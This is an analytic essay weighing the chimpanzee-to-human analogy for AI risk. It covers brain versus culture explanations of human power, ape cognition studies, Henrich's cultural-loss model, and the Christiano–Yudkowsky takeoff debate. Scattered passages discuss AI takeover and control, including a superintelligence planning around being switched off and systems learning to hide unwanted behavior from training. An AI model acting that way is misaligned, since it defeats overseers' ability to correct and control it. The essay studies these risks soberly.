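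Yudkowsky thinks there could be another divide between humans and AI, and is "extremely skeptical that all the big thresholds are already in our past". In Greg Egan's novel *Schild's Ladder*, any mind that reaches the human level can think about anything thinkable, so nothing is left to gain from greater generality. Yudkowsky doubts this, partly because many people try to learn linear algebra and fail. Such a person could in principle simulate von Neumann's brain by hand on an endless paper tape, but would still not understand linear algebra. Yudkowsky also lists abilities that humans lack and an AI might have, such as expanding onto more hardware, rewriting its own code and carrying out very long chains of reasoning without error.

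His list makes another divide plausible, but it does not show that crossing one would matter as much as the step from chimpanzees to humans did. The LessWrong post's author saw no reason to be 90% confident that another divide exists.

Another commenter under the post objected that the cleverer side does not always win a conflict. In the game of chicken, two drivers head towards each other and the one who swerves loses. A driver who visibly throws away the steering wheel beats any opponent who wants to live, however clever. This tactic only works if the opponent understands the threat. Chimpanzees cannot make such a threat to humanity, but humans might be able to threaten an AI that depends on their power stations. This is one reason to expect humans to fare better against AI than chimpanzees have against humans.

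### The long delay before humans had much power

Humans had human brains long before they became dominant. A commenter under *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals* quotes David Chapman's *Better without AI*: "for hundreds of thousands of years humans were not more powerful than chimpanzees". The oldest known fossils of our species are about 300,000 years old, and farming began about 12,000 years ago. Bostrom says that if the Earth were one year old, the human species would be ten minutes old and the industrial era would have started two seconds ago. On that scale, industry has existed for about one three-hundredth of our species' time on Earth. The brain does not seem to have changed much in the last few minutes of that year, so a difference in brains cannot by itself explain why people became so powerful when they did.

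But Chapman overstates his case. Before they farmed, people with stone tools settled every continent except Antarctica, while chimpanzees stayed in Africa. Most of the largest land animals in Australia and the Americas died out after people arrived, although researchers disagree about how much of this the climate caused. Humans were thus far more powerful than chimpanzees well before farming, though most of our species' history had passed by then.

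The usual reply is that AI would not have to wait, because it would start with modern science and industry and, as Bostrom says, would invent things on "digital timescales". Both points are plausible, since current models already learn from much of what people have written and work faster than people do. But the argument now relies on knowledge and speed as well as quality, so it no longer shows that a modest difference in quality would be enough. Humans also have this knowledge, so it would not give AI an advantage over them.

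The comparison is even weaker for technological progress than for control. Chimpanzee technology barely changes. Mercader and colleagues (2007) dug up stones in Ivory Coast that chimpanzees had used to crack nuts 4,300 years ago, and chimpanzees in the region still crack nuts in much the same way. Almost any sustained progress would outpace that. An AI would have to outpace a civilization that already advances quickly. Humans, unlike chimpanzees, could also speed up their own research by copying whatever they understood of the AI's methods.

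### Humans are building AI

AI developers decide whether to build an AI, choose what it learns from, test it before release and decide which tools it may use. Chimpanzees did not decide to create humans, and they could not study early humans, train them or lock them up. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, treats this difference as more important than the weaknesses in the animal evidence.

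The main reply is that developers control the process better than they control the result. Bensinger and colleagues describe modern AI systems as "grown" because training automatically adjusts a network until it performs well, and engineers cannot explain why the finished system makes a particular choice. Bensinger and colleagues add that punishing unwanted behavior in training may teach a system to hide it. Carlsmith accepts that control over the process may not be enough to get the outcomes people want.

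Bostrom replies differently, by asking why chimpanzees and Neanderthals never switched humanity off, although they had good reasons to. He answers that humans anticipate threats and plan around them, and that a superintelligence would do this much better. This reply works well if AI is as far above humans as humans are above chimpanzees. But if the gap were modest, people would still understand many of the AI's plans and could check its work with the help of other AIs. Having built the AI therefore helps humans most when the gap is small, which is the case the argument is supposed to cover.

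This difference between AI and evolution mainly affects whether humans can control AI. Even a perfectly obedient AI could outpace human science, and power might then pass to its developer.

### How intelligence becomes power

Carlsmith calls the argument "suggestive, but far from airtight". He points out that chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice but never controlled their fate. Human control over other species also has limits; rats, for example, are hard to get rid of.

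He keeps a more cautious version of the argument. Intelligent agents can transform their surroundings in pursuit of their goals, as humans have done most clearly. Creating agents much more intelligent than people would greatly increase this power in the world, so it is reasonable to expect dramatic effects and to wonder whether people could control them. This version avoids most of the objections to the animal comparison, but it is a reason for caution rather than a prediction. Because it concerns agents "much more intelligent" than people, it also doesn't support the claim that a small gap would be enough.

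Carlsmith also notes that a single human, without help or education, would probably do worse than a chimpanzee in many environments. The original argument compares one human brain with one chimpanzee brain, and then compares the power of billions of people and their machines with that of a few hundred thousand chimpanzees, so it needs an explanation of how the first difference led to the second. Pinker (2010), in *The Cognitive Niche*, argues that intelligence, social life and language evolved together, and that language makes knowledge more valuable because people can trade it. On this account, the cognitive difference between humans and chimpanzees is a combination of abilities, and an AI could exceed people in one of them without gaining the power that humans got from all of them together.

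Brock (2026) makes the complaint more bluntly in *The Gorilla Is Not an Argument*, writing that the gorilla comparison gives listeners "a picture of helplessness" but does not establish which abilities would put people in the gorilla's position. Brock thinks anyone making the argument should say what the machine could do and how that would give it power over people who may oppose it. Instead, Brock says, the popular version treats intelligence as something that can be added to a machine until the machine becomes our master.

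Supporters of the comparison can name some of these abilities. Transpolitica's *The Control Problem* lists three reasons why gorillas, elephants and tigers do not overwhelm people: technology such as spears and tranquilliser guns, numbers, and cunning. An AI might have all three. But the number of copies it could run would depend on chips and electricity that people currently own, and it would need better technology than people, who already have missiles and antivirus software.

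In the reply that MIRI published, Yudkowsky suggests how a more capable opponent may win. He imagines showing someone in 1517 the design of a modern air conditioner. That person could not tell that it would cool a house, because nobody then knew how the temperature of a gas depends on its pressure. Likewise, the weaker side may not recognize the opponent's methods as a threat, even after seeing the plans. This answers part of Brock's complaint, since people cannot prepare a defence against something they cannot foresee. However, people in 1517 had much the same brains as people today, so the example shows the effect of a lead in knowledge, which an AI would first have to acquire.

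Carlsmith's own argument for concern about AI meets Brock's demand more directly. Carlsmith asks whether AI will outperform the best humans at tasks that bring significant power today, such as scientific research, engineering, persuasion, and business, military and political strategy. Researchers can test AI on at least some of these tasks. They can also ask how much power each task would bring, which the comparison with gorillas does not address.

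### Translating the gap into a unit for AI

If all the premises are true, the gap in cognitive ability between humans and chimpanzees is large enough for one kind of mind to control another's fate. A much smaller gap might also be enough, but nobody can find out from living species, because every species between chimpanzees and humans is extinct. The comparison therefore gives at best an upper limit on the smallest gap needed, and applying that limit to AI would require measuring the gap in a unit that also fits AI.

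Human brains are about three times the size of chimpanzee brains, but tripling the size of a model would not necessarily produce a similar difference in ability, so brain size is not a usable measure of the gap. Yudkowsky himself argues that the benefit of more hardware keeps changing as algorithms improve, so no fixed amount of computing power marks the threshold. Evolutionary time is not a usable measure either, because nobody knows how many training runs correspond to 250,000 generations. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, adds that evolution was not selecting for the ability to develop technology, whereas AI developers constantly select for useful abilities.

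Direct measures of ability also depend on the task. Chimpanzees would score zero at designing rockets, so no finite ratio describes the human lead at that task. In Inoue and Matsuzawa (2007), a trained young chimpanzee beat university students at remembering numerals shown on a screen for a fraction of a second, although later studies found that people improve greatly with practice. A company that wanted to keep its AI less than one "chimpanzee-to-human" step ahead of people could not tell from perplexity, time horizons or any other existing measure whether it had succeeded.

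## Whether brains or culture explain human dominance

The comparison with chimpanzees assumes that humans dominate because of their greater cognitive ability. Many anthropologists instead emphasize cumulative culture, which gives people knowledge and techniques that no individual could have invented. If culture explains most of human power, an AI somewhat smarter than the best scientist would not have the advantage over humans that humans have over chimpanzees, because it would be competing with people who can draw on everything humanity has learned.

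### Henrich's account

Joseph Henrich, an anthropologist at Harvard, gave the best-known version of the cultural explanation in his book *The Secret of Our Success* (2015). Clarke and Heyes (2016) summarise his argument in *The swashbuckling anthropologist*. They write that humans can live in so many habitats, and dominate most of the animals there, because of the technological and social products of cumulative culture, not the "smartness" of individuals. In Harvard Magazine's *What Makes Humans Smart?*, Henrich points out that ants spread around the world by evolving into about 14,000 species, while humans remained one species and invented tools for different environments, such as kayaks and snow houses for the Arctic.

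Henrich thinks culture also changed human genes. Cooking partly digests food before anyone eats it, so our ancestors no longer needed large stomachs and long colons, and evolution shrank both. Tools made strength less valuable and nimble fingers more valuable. Culture also favored larger brains and longer childhoods, because the more useful knowledge a group had, the more a child gained from being good at learning it. Better learners then preserved more knowledge and added to it, which made learning even more valuable. Henrich believes this feedback caused the human brain to triple in size over the past two million years.

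In this account, the large brain is partly a product of culture and evolved mainly to learn what others knew. *Machiavellian strategist or cultural learner?* describes the main rival hypothesis, that brains grew because people gained from outwitting their companions. Skulls show a brain's size but not what advantage it gave, so most of the evidence comes from living animals and people.

Wild Sumatran orangutans are more sociable than Bornean ones and have more chances to learn from each other. *Cognitive differences between orang-utan species* (Forss, Willems and colleagues, 2016) tested both species in zoos, where their surroundings were similar, and found that the Sumatrans solved problems better. This fits the idea that evolving to learn from others also makes animals better at solving problems on their own. If so, brains and culture are not entirely separate explanations for human dominance,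 although a comparison of only two species cannot rule out other causes.

### Toddlers and apes

*Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition* (Herrmann, Call and colleagues, 2007) compared two predictions. If humans simply have more general intelligence than apes, young children should be ahead of apes by a similar amount on every kind of task. If humans are instead specialised for learning from others, children at some age should be far ahead on social tasks but no better with physical objects.

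Researchers gave the same 16 tasks to 105 German children aged two and a half, 106 chimpanzees and 32 orangutans. The physical tasks involved following a hidden reward as it moved, comparing quantities and using tools. The social tasks involved copying a solution, understanding gestures and working out what someone was trying to do. Each participant spent three to five hours on the tests over several days.

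| Share of trials correct | Children | Chimpanzees | Orangutans |
|---|---|---|---|
| All physical tasks | 68% | 68% | 59% |
| All social tasks | 74% | 36% | 33% |
| Copying a demonstrated solution | 86% | 10% | 7% |
| Using a stick to reach a reward | 23% | 74% | 38% |

A toddler's brain is more than twice the size of an adult chimpanzee's, so their equal scores on physical tasks count against the idea that a bigger primate brain is better at everything. But the study's design partly explains the equal scores. Mongabay's *Toddlers have higher social cognition skills than apes* (2007) quotes *Science* as saying that the researchers chose an age at which children have about the same physical skills as chimpanzees. The children's large lead on social tasks at that age is more informative.

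Even that lead has more than one explanation. The children also beat the chimpanzees on three tasks about physical causes, such as working out from a noise which cup held the reward. Herrmann and colleagues acknowledge that the distinctive human ability may be understanding hidden causes in general, including other people's intentions. Such an ability would be closer to general intelligence, and an AI could have more of it than people do. Another possible explanation is that the apes had to interpret the behavior of another species, although Herrmann and colleagues found no sign in earlier studies that this affected the results.

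The tests may also be unable to detect differences in general ability. Schmitt, Pankau and Fischer (2012), in *Old World Monkeys Compare to Apes in the Primate Cognition Test Battery*, gave them to 18 macaques and baboons, whose scores were largely comparable to those of the apes. *Ravens parallel great apes in physical and social cognitive skills* reports similar results for a bird. If the tests barely separate macaques from chimpanzees, equal scores for chimpanzees and toddlers are weak evidence that the two think about objects equally well.

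### Chimpanzee memory

Inoue and Matsuzawa's numeral experiment seemed to show that chimpanzee brains are better than ours at something basic. A screen showed five numerals for 210 milliseconds and then covered them with white squares, which the participant had to touch in the order of the numerals they hid. The young chimpanzee Ayumu succeeded about 79% of the time. The university students managed about 40%, according to Sohn's *Primate memory showdown*, but did about as well as Ayumu when they had 650 milliseconds to look.

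Ayumu had practiced the task over many sessions, but the students had not. *Memory for the order of briefly presented numerals in humans* (Silberberg and Kearns, 2009) reports that two people reached Ayumu's accuracy after practicing. *Humans 1, Chimps 0* (Collins, 2024) reports that in 2010 Cook and Wilson trained two students to do better than Ayumu. However, Matsuzawa told CBS News that three students still trailed the young chimpanzees after six months of training. The samples are tiny, but two independent groups found that trained people can match Ayumu, which is enough to reject the claim that people cannot.

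Collins also cites a 2022 review by Read and colleagues, which estimated that chimpanzees can hold about two items in working memory, roughly as many as children of four or five and fewer than adults. This is evidence for the brain explanation, because someone who can keep only two things in mind would struggle to learn a procedure with many interdependent steps, however good the teacher.

### Stranded explorers

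Henrich's strongest evidence comes from comparing people with similar brains but different inherited knowledge. European explorers stranded in the Arctic or Australia often could not find food or make suitable clothes in places where local people had lived for thousands of years. Robert Burke and William Wills died beside Cooper Creek in Australia in 1861. They had copied the local Yandruwandha people in eating nardoo, a fern, but apparently did not prepare it safely. Their companion John King survived because the Yandruwandha took him in.

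Such cases show that a human brain is not enough to survive in an unfamiliar place, even with some European equipment. They are a biased sample, since explorers who coped are less memorable. Everyone in them also had a human brain, so we cannot use them to measure how much of the difference between humans and chimpanzees comes from brains. King was able to learn to live among the Yandruwandha, but a chimpanzee could not have learned most of what they knew.

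### Islands and the size of the population

If power comes from accumulated knowledge, larger and better-connected populations might accumulate more knowledge. Michelle Kline and Robert Boyd tested this in 2010 by comparing the fishing tools that ten Pacific island groups had when Europeans arrived. They counted the kinds of tool and the working parts in each, as Ridley explains in *Pacific fishing technology and the catallaxy*. A stick for prying clams off a reef has one part, while a baited crab trap has 16.

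Hawaii had 275,000 people and 71 kinds of tool, while Malekula had 1,100 people and 13 kinds. Nobody thinks Hawaiians were more intelligent than the people of Malekula, so this is a difference in technology without a difference in intelligence. It is modest compared with the difference in population, since Hawaii had 250 times as many people but only about 5.5 times as many kinds of tool, or about 24% more for each doubling of the population. Contact with other islands also seemed to help. Yap, which had many trading partners, had 43 kinds of tool, while the remote Santa Cruz islands had 24 with almost as many people.

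Ten island groups is a small sample, and larger samples give mixed results. *Population Size and Cultural Evolution in Nonindustrial Food-Producing Societies* found that population size accounted for 27% of the variation in the number of tools among 40 small-scale societies, and 39% of the variation in the total number of tool parts. But *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity* (Vaesen, Collard and colleagues, 2016) counted eight studies that tested population size alongside another possible cause, and only two found the predicted effect. In four, the complexity of tools was related only to measures of environmental risk.

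Henrich, Boyd and colleagues replied in *Understanding cumulative cultural evolution* that the negative studies had measured the wrong population. They argued that studies should count everyone who shares information, so a small band that trades ideas with its neighbours is part of a much larger population. They also objected that the list counted similar datasets three times and included a study with no test. The reply is reasonable, but it makes the theory harder to refute, because any small group with complex tools might have had contacts that nobody recorded.

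### A model of cultural loss, and Tasmania

Rising seas cut Tasmania off from mainland Australia between 12,000 and 10,000 years ago. In 2004 Henrich proposed that the islanders then slowly lost skills because too few people were left to learn from. In his model, each generation tries to copy its most skilled member. Most learners do worse than the person they copy, but a lucky or gifted few do better, and the next generation copies the best of them. The average change in skill per generation is

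change = −a + b × (0.577 + ln N)

where N is the number of people sharing information, a is how far a typical learner falls short, and b is how much learners vary. Skill grows when N is above e^(a/b − 0.577) and declines when it is below.

Suppose a is seven times b. The threshold is then about 616 people, so a group of 4,000 improves and a group of 400 slowly gets worse. If teaching improves enough to halve a, the threshold falls to about 19. In this model, a moderate improvement in how accurately people pass on a skill can help a group more than a huge increase in its size.

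Vaesen and colleagues object that people in small societies learn mostly from their parents, not from the best practitioner. If everyone copied only their parents, the model would predict no accumulation. Henrich and colleagues answer that people usually learn first from their parents and later from experts. Aka boys in central Africa, for example, learn hunting from great elephant hunters. If learners copy the best person only a fraction p of the time, the whole formula is multiplied by p, so change is slower but the threshold stays the same. Vaesen's earlier study, *Cumulative Cultural Evolution and Demography* (2012), found that Henrich's model largely survived changes to its assumptions.

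The historical evidence fits the theory less well than the mathematics does. According to Vaesen and colleagues, bone points are the only kind of artifact that Tasmanians are known to have given up, probably about 4,000 years ago. These were easy to make by breaking a bone and rubbing the end on a rough surface. Tasmanians continued to make harder things, including woven baskets, waterproof shelters and seaworthy bark canoes. Henrich and colleagues deferred their discussion of Tasmania to a separate paper and said that little in the theory depends on the Tasmanian case.

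They put more weight on laboratory experiments, in which researchers can control who learns from whom. In one by Derex and colleagues (2013), groups saw how to make a simple tool and a more rewarding complex one, and small groups were much more likely to permanently lose the complex one. *Increasing population size can inhibit cumulative cultural evolution* reports a contrary result. People made paper planes after seeing either one earlier participant's plane or several, and the planes flew further over the generations only when each person had seen one. Seeing more designs may have overloaded people's working memory, a limit that an AI might not have.

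The dispute is about whether population size determines how fast techniques accumulate. Neither side denies that people depend on inherited techniques, so the cultural explanation of human power would hold even if Henrich were wrong about Tasmania.

### Animals that learn what they could not invent

Until recently, many researchers thought that only humans could learn things from others that they could not have worked out alone. Two studies published in March 2024 challenged this.

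In *Chimpanzees use social information to acquire a skill they fail to innovate*, Van Leeuwen, DeTroy and colleagues gave two groups of chimpanzees a puzzle box that required several steps in order. No chimpanzee opened it in three months. The researchers then trained one chimpanzee in each group, and 14 others learned from them. In *Bumblebees socially learn behaviour too complex to innovate alone*, Bridges, Royka and colleagues used a two-step box whose first step brought no reward. They had to reward that step temporarily to train some bees, but about a third of the bees that watched the trained ones learned to open the box without that extra reward.

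In both experiments, researchers taught the first animal the solution, so the results show that chimpanzees and bees can copy what they could not invent themselves, but not that they build one improvement on another for generations. The results still suggest that humans differ less by having a new ability than by copying accurately enough for knowledge to accumulate faster than it is lost. Henrich's model has such a threshold, at which a moderate increase in accuracy turns steady loss into steady growth.

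### Steps from zero to one

In *Chimps, Humans, and AI*, the philosopher Magnus Vinding uses the cultural explanation to argue that the human lead over chimpanzees cannot happen again. He describes two steps that humans took "from zero to one". The first was symbolic language, which lets people represent complex concepts and pass them on. Chimpanzees have no physics, while people can already predict the motion of the planets very accurately, so he argues that a greater mind could only improve the accuracy slightly. The second was cumulative technology. Many animals use sticks and stones, but humans improve their ancestors' inventions, store knowledge in books and disks, and use energy from far beyond their own bodies. A superintelligence could have larger memories and more energy, but Vinding regards these as differences of degree, like the improvements humanity already makes every year.

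Vinding also argues that most of this advance came through culture, after humans had evolved, so anyone who attributes it to individual brains will expect too much from a better "brain" in a single machine. He concludes that a sudden takeoff by one AI is unlikely, but says this is no reason to be complacent about the risks.

He quotes two other writers who make a related argument about understanding. Hanson responded to the idea that future machines will be as incomprehensible to us as we are to goldfish. He wrote that goldfish cannot understand people because they apparently cannot think abstractly at all, whereas people can and already know a lot about minds in general. Naam made the same argument about a computer built around an entire star. People can calculate how much computing it could do over the star's lifetime and how long its signals would take to reach another star, and they can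 use game theory to describe competition inside it. Naam argued that if history ever had a singularity, meaning a point beyond which earlier minds could not have understood what followed, it was when humans evolved complex symbolic reasoning.

Hanson and Naam give good reasons to think that people could understand a superintelligence in general terms, but this does not ensure that people could predict or stop its plans. A person who knows the rules of chess and game theory still loses to a grandmaster, despite understanding what the grandmaster is doing in Naam's sense.

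Vinding's conclusion is harder to establish. A first step such as inventing language can happen only once, but that does not rule out a different step of similar importance. People developed writing, mathematics and experimental science long after they had language, and each was also a move from having none of something to having some. Someone living before writing could have argued, much like Vinding, that humans already had symbols and could only use them better. Vinding's argument does show that the step from chimpanzees to humans is not by itself evidence that another such step is coming.

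He also underestimates how unevenly knowledge has advanced. The theory of planetary motion has little room for improvement, but people still cannot stop ageing, cure most dementia or predict an economy two years ahead. An AI that advanced those fields as far as physics has advanced would change the world enormously, whether or not that counted as a zero-to-one step.

### Whether human minds are already universal

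In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), the physicist David Deutsch gives a more ambitious reason to doubt that AI could be to us as we are to chimpanzees. He argues that people are "universal explainers", able to understand anything that can be understood. He compares this with computers. A simple calculator can do only certain calculations, but a machine that can follow any program can do every calculation that any other computer can, given enough time and memory. If minds work the same way, an AI could think faster and remember more than people, but it could not think of anything that people could never understand. People could also use technology to add speed and memory to their own minds.

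The analogy is exact for computers because Alan Turing and others proved theorems about what machines can compute, but no comparable theorem exists for understanding. Yudkowsky's example of someone simulating von Neumann on paper tape suggests that following every step of a program is not the same as understanding the result. People may be able to explain everything, but if they couldn't, our own experience would not reveal it, since nobody can list the ideas that people are unable to have.

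Even if Deutsch is right, universality doesn't determine how long understanding takes. A modest computer can do a billion simple operations in a second. A person doing one per second without sleeping could complete the same calculation, but it would take almost 32 years, too late for the answer to be useful. So universality would rule out an absolute barrier between human and AI minds, but it wouldn't limit the practical gap.

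### Culture needs a brain that can carry it

A more direct reply to the cultural explanation is that chimpanzees cannot absorb human culture even when people try to teach it to them. In the late 1940s the psychologists Keith and Catherine Hayes raised a chimpanzee called Viki in their home like a child. After years of training she could say about four words. Vocal anatomy was part of the problem, and apes such as the bonobo Kanzi have done better with gestures and symbols. But no ape raised by people has learned to read a textbook.

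Human children, by contrast, can create some culture almost from nothing. Deaf children in Nicaragua had no common sign language when new schools brought them together in the late 1970s. They began with gestures they had used at home, and within a few years younger pupils had turned the shared signs into a language with its own grammar. Senghas, Kita and Özyürek (2004) found that the younger signers, without being taught to, used separate signs for a movement's manner and direction, such as "rolling" and "downward", whereas hearing Nicaraguans usually expressed both in one gesture.

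Together with Henrich's explorers, these cases suggest that brains explain why humans have cumulative culture and chimpanzees have very little. They also suggest that culture explains why people today can do so much more than people 100,000 years ago, whose brains were much like ours. Culture may also explain why larger brains did not save the Neanderthals. *On the antiquity of language* attributes their simpler technology mainly to their small population, about a tenth that of the modern humans who replaced them in Europe. This explanation relies on the disputed link between population and technology.

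The comparison of toddlers with apes fits this division, but it doesn't show how much adults differ, because Herrmann and colleagues did not test human adults. They compared chimpanzees aged ten on average with children who still had several years of rapid development ahead of them. They expect human adults to be better than apes at all kinds of tasks, and attribute this largely to what children learn from their culture. The figures for working memory suggest that some of the difference also comes from the brain maturing. No experiment has separated the effects of culture and maturation, because that would require raising children without any culture.

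### What AI inherits

Supporters of the brain explanation reply that AI starts with the benefit of human culture, because developers train language models on a large share of what people have published. This gives an AI a large advantage over any one person, who can read only a tiny fraction of that material. A model trained on texts about virology, statistics and chip design may also find connections that specialists miss.

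Human civilization has the same knowledge that AI inherits, though, and this inheritance could even be a reason to expect smoother AI progress. Human ancestors became better learners while the stock of knowledge was growing, so each change made the other more valuable. Successive AI models learn from roughly the same stock, apart from what people and AIs have added in the meantime, so AI can gain only once from having access to culture at all.

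Much useful knowledge has also never been published. Burke and Wills knew that people ate nardoo but apparently not how to prepare it. Factories and laboratories depend on similar know-how, which workers learn by watching each other and often never write down. An AI would have to get this knowledge from people who have it, from cameras and instruments, or from its own practice.

### Passing on a skill by copying it

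AI could also pass on knowledge better than any human culture has. Training a surgeon takes decades, and most of what the surgeon has learned is lost at death. A neural network stores what it has learned in its weights, the numbers that training adjusts, and a computer can copy those exactly. If one system learns a skill, every system of the same design can have it as soon as it receives a copy of the weights. Language was an enormous improvement on imitation because it passed on knowledge more accurately, so a method that loses nothing might be the kind of step that Vinding thinks cannot be repeated.

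In Henrich's model, exact copying reduces the loss a to zero, so a population of any size can keep what it knows. But it also reduces b, the variation between learners, to zero, so the population discovers nothing new and every copy makes the same mistakes. To make progress, the copies must learn different things and then combine them, which is harder than copying a file.

Researchers can partly combine skills that separate copies of a model have learned. In *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic* (2022), Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues trained copies of one model on different tasks, calculated how each copy's weights had changed, and added the changes together. The combined model was nearly as good at two image-recognition tasks as the copies trained on each one, but it fell further behind as they added more tasks. AI systems can also write down what they learn for others to read, as people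 do. This works between systems with different designs but loses some detail.

Whether AI's ability to share skills directly amounts to a new threshold depends on what limits progress now. If the limits are the slow training of experts and poor communication between them, AI could accumulate knowledge much faster than people do, even if no single system were cleverer than a good scientist. Better sharing would help much less if progress is limited by how quickly experiments produce results.

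### The gap that each explanation implies

If brains are the main reason humans dominate, AI should be compared with the best individual human thinker. A modest advantage in individual ability may then be enough for AI to outpace civilization, because knowledge and technology would follow from it, as they did for humans, and probably faster. The first AI clearly better than any scientist at forming new concepts would be a reason for alarm even if only a few copies were running.

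If culture is the main explanation, an AI has to exceed both civilization's accumulated knowledge and the rate at which civilization adds to it. Suppose civilization has 100 units of useful knowledge and adds 3 a year, while an AI starts with 80 and adds 6. If neither learns from the other, the AI outpaces civilization from the first year but takes almost seven years to match its total knowledge. If people learn half of what the AI discovers, civilization also gains 6 units a year, and the AI never catches up. The numbers are invented, but the example shows why secrecy may matter as much as ability.

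The cultural explanation can be at least as worrying as the one based on brains. Ships, weapons, organization and disease helped European empires conquer peoples whose brains were no different from their own. So a group can gain power over another without its members being more intelligent, and an AI population that accumulated enough knowledge of its own might do the same.

Henrich's feedback between genes and culture suggests a third possibility. A small change in individuals may matter a great deal, but only if it improves how they learn from each other. For AI, the ability to retain, share and build on discoveries would then matter more than a higher score on any one problem. Time horizons and TasteVal would probably not detect such a change, since both test how well a system does on separate tasks, not how much a population of systems learns over time.

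## Whether one generation of AI models could open a comparable gap

Developers improve their AI models in generations, such as from GPT-3 to GPT-4. Some people think that one generation could matter as much as the step from chimpanzees to humans did. If so, a developer could train a model much like its last one, only larger, and open a capability gap that nobody expected. The case for this depends on why human abilities rose so abruptly and whether the abilities of AI models have risen in a similar way.

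### Neurons and parameters

Scott Alexander compares the growth of AI models with that of primate brains in an account of a debate between Yudkowsky and Christiano on his blog, Astral Codex Ten. By his rough figures, a chimpanzee has four times as many neurons as a rhesus monkey, and a human has four times as many as a chimpanzee. The first increase made little difference to the rest of the world, but the second brought mathematics, guns and spaceships. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, had about a hundred times as many parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network) as GPT-2. Alexander, giving Yudkowsky's side, writes that developers may keep multiplying parameters by a hundred every few years, getting modest improvements most times but once getting an AI that conquers the world.

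Better counts make the contrast sharper. Herculano-Houzel and colleagues (2007) found about 1.7 billion neurons in a rhesus monkey's cortex, less than a quarter of the number in a chimpanzee's. The step from chimpanzees to humans only a little more than doubled the number, yet it had a much larger effect than the step from monkeys to chimpanzees.

Parameters are a poor counterpart to neurons, though, because they are more like synapses, the connections between neurons, and each neuron has thousands of those. GPT-3 also learned from far more text than GPT-2, so size was not the only change. OpenAI has not published parameter counts for GPT-4 or its main successors, so outsiders cannot say how many hundredfold increases have followed GPT-3. The comparison shows that equal increases in the size of a thinking system can have very unequal effects, but it does not help predict which increase will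 matter.

A much smaller jump of this kind happened among the models OpenAI trained for GPT-3. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann et al., 2020) compared eight models of the same design but different sizes. The second-largest, with 13 billion parameters, solved about half of the two-digit additions and less than 10% of the three-digit ones. The largest, with 175 billion, solved all of the two-digit additions and 80% of the three-digit ones.

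Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) argued that much of this suddenness comes from the scoring. A sum counts as correct only if every digit is correct. If a model gets each of n digits right with probability p, and the errors are independent, its score is

score = p^n

If an answer has four digits and all must be right, improving the accuracy on each digit, p, from 0.6 to 0.95 raises the score from 13% to 81%. Scoring the digits separately would show a steady improvement.

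But all-or-nothing scoring is appropriate for many valuable tasks, such as writing a proof, where one false step invalidates the result. If a task has 100 steps and a single mistake ruins it, a model that gets 99% of steps right will succeed 37% of the time, and one that gets 99.9% right will succeed 90% of the time. A small gain in reliability from one generation to the next could therefore change what models can accomplish quite abruptly. People would have some warning, though, because the weaker model could already do many tasks of 20 or 50 steps.

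Alexander illustrates the same idea with an imaginary AI whose IQ triples every year. The year it goes from 5 to 15 produces a minor paper about a benchmark, while the year it goes from 66 to 200 transforms society. IQ scores can't meaningfully be multiplied this way, but progress that is steady on one scale can be abrupt on the scale people care about.

### Christiano's objection

Christiano thinks powerful AI will follow weaker versions that are already very useful. He expects world output to double within some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. At the current rate, doubling takes about 25 years.

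Human evolution looks like a counterexample. Alexander compares the 500 million years since the Cambrian period to the history of AI since 1955, though he admits the comparison is very forced. On that scale, the seven million years since humans and chimpanzees shared a common ancestor correspond to about one year of AI research. An AI as capable as a chimpanzee probably could not double world output, so on this timetable human-level AI would arrive with hardly any economic warning.

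Christiano replied that chimpanzees are a bad guide, because natural selection was not favoring the abilities that later made humans powerful. His argument goes roughly as follows:

1. Chimpanzees survived and bred mostly by doing things other than making technology, doing science or building on each other's knowledge.
2. Their skill at those activities could therefore stay far below what small changes to their brains would have allowed.
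3. Selection has no foresight, and it acts mainly on individuals. Someone who passes on knowledge helps the group but gains little personally, so the enormous eventual benefit to humanity did not count for much.
4. Once circumstances made these abilities useful to individuals, they could improve very fast, because all the easy changes were still available.
5. AI developers want useful models and test for usefulness all the time. They make easy and valuable changes as they find them, so few are left to arrive all at once.

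Alexander compares a chimpanzee to a company that designs excellent products but forgot to set up a sales department. Once it sets one up, sales go from almost nothing to millions overnight. A company that had sought profit from the start would never see such a jump.

Christiano's argument is about how AI's usefulness grows, and it leaves open how far it will grow. He still gave a sudden takeoff about a one-in-three chance. Even if he is right that growth will be gradual, a series of ordinary generations could add up to a dangerous gap, although people would have more warning.

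### Yudkowsky's reply

Yudkowsky answered that evolution did not select humans for science either. It selected them for chipping flint axes, making water pouches and outwitting other humans. The resulting brain was general enough to design a nuclear power station, which requires physics, chemistry, metallurgy and more. Chimpanzees are nearly useless for such work because they lack that generality. In his view, the change was broader than a few neglected skills.

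He accepted that generality should grow along a different curve when developers aim for it directly. AI systems of the time, such as GPT-3 and the game-playing program MuZero, already covered a wide range of problems, though he thought them less deeply intelligent than a chimpanzee. But he rejected the confident forecast that an AI with nearly human depth, covering most fields and having perhaps a tenth of the impact, must come before one with full human depth, breadth and impact.

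Alexander also doubted that size was the main cause of past leaps. The Wright brothers did not succeed by giving an earlier aeroplane four times the wingspan, and the Hiroshima bomb was not a bigger version of an ordinary one. He inferred that transformative AI would come from a new discovery rather than from adding parameters to GPT-3. Later developments only partly fit this prediction. Today's leading models still begin with the same kind of training as GPT-3, but their developers have added a second kind that made them much better at reasoning.

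Examples from other technologies support both sides. Yudkowsky's include AlphaGo, which was suddenly much better than earlier Go programs, while Christiano's include chess programs, which improved gradually for decades. Go and chess are very similar problems, so it's hard to see how anyone could have known beforehand which one AI in general would resemble. Alexander was eventually persuaded that the chimpanzee comparison deserves little weight. He also complained that Yudkowsky keeps returning to it despite saying that people should reason about how AI works instead of trading analogies.

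### Ngo's doubts

In *Continuing the takeoffs debate* (2020), the AI researcher Richard Ngo divided Christiano's argument into two claims and estimated the probability of each. He gave roughly 50% to the claim that simple changes would have made chimpanzees, or some other animal, much better at accumulating culture, and roughly 30% to the claim that people will continually pursue every simple and powerful improvement to AI. If the two claims are independent, the whole argument has about a 15% chance of being right.

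On the first claim, Ngo considered three explanations for why animals have so little culture, and gave each a probability. Culture might be of little use to a species without fairly high general intelligence (40%), useful but not something evolution selects for directly (45%), or too complicated for such a species to evolve (15%). Only the second explanation supports Christiano. If either of the others is right, culture becomes useful or possible only above some level of general ability, and an AI could gain something similar quite suddenly even if its developers had consistently aimed at usefulness.

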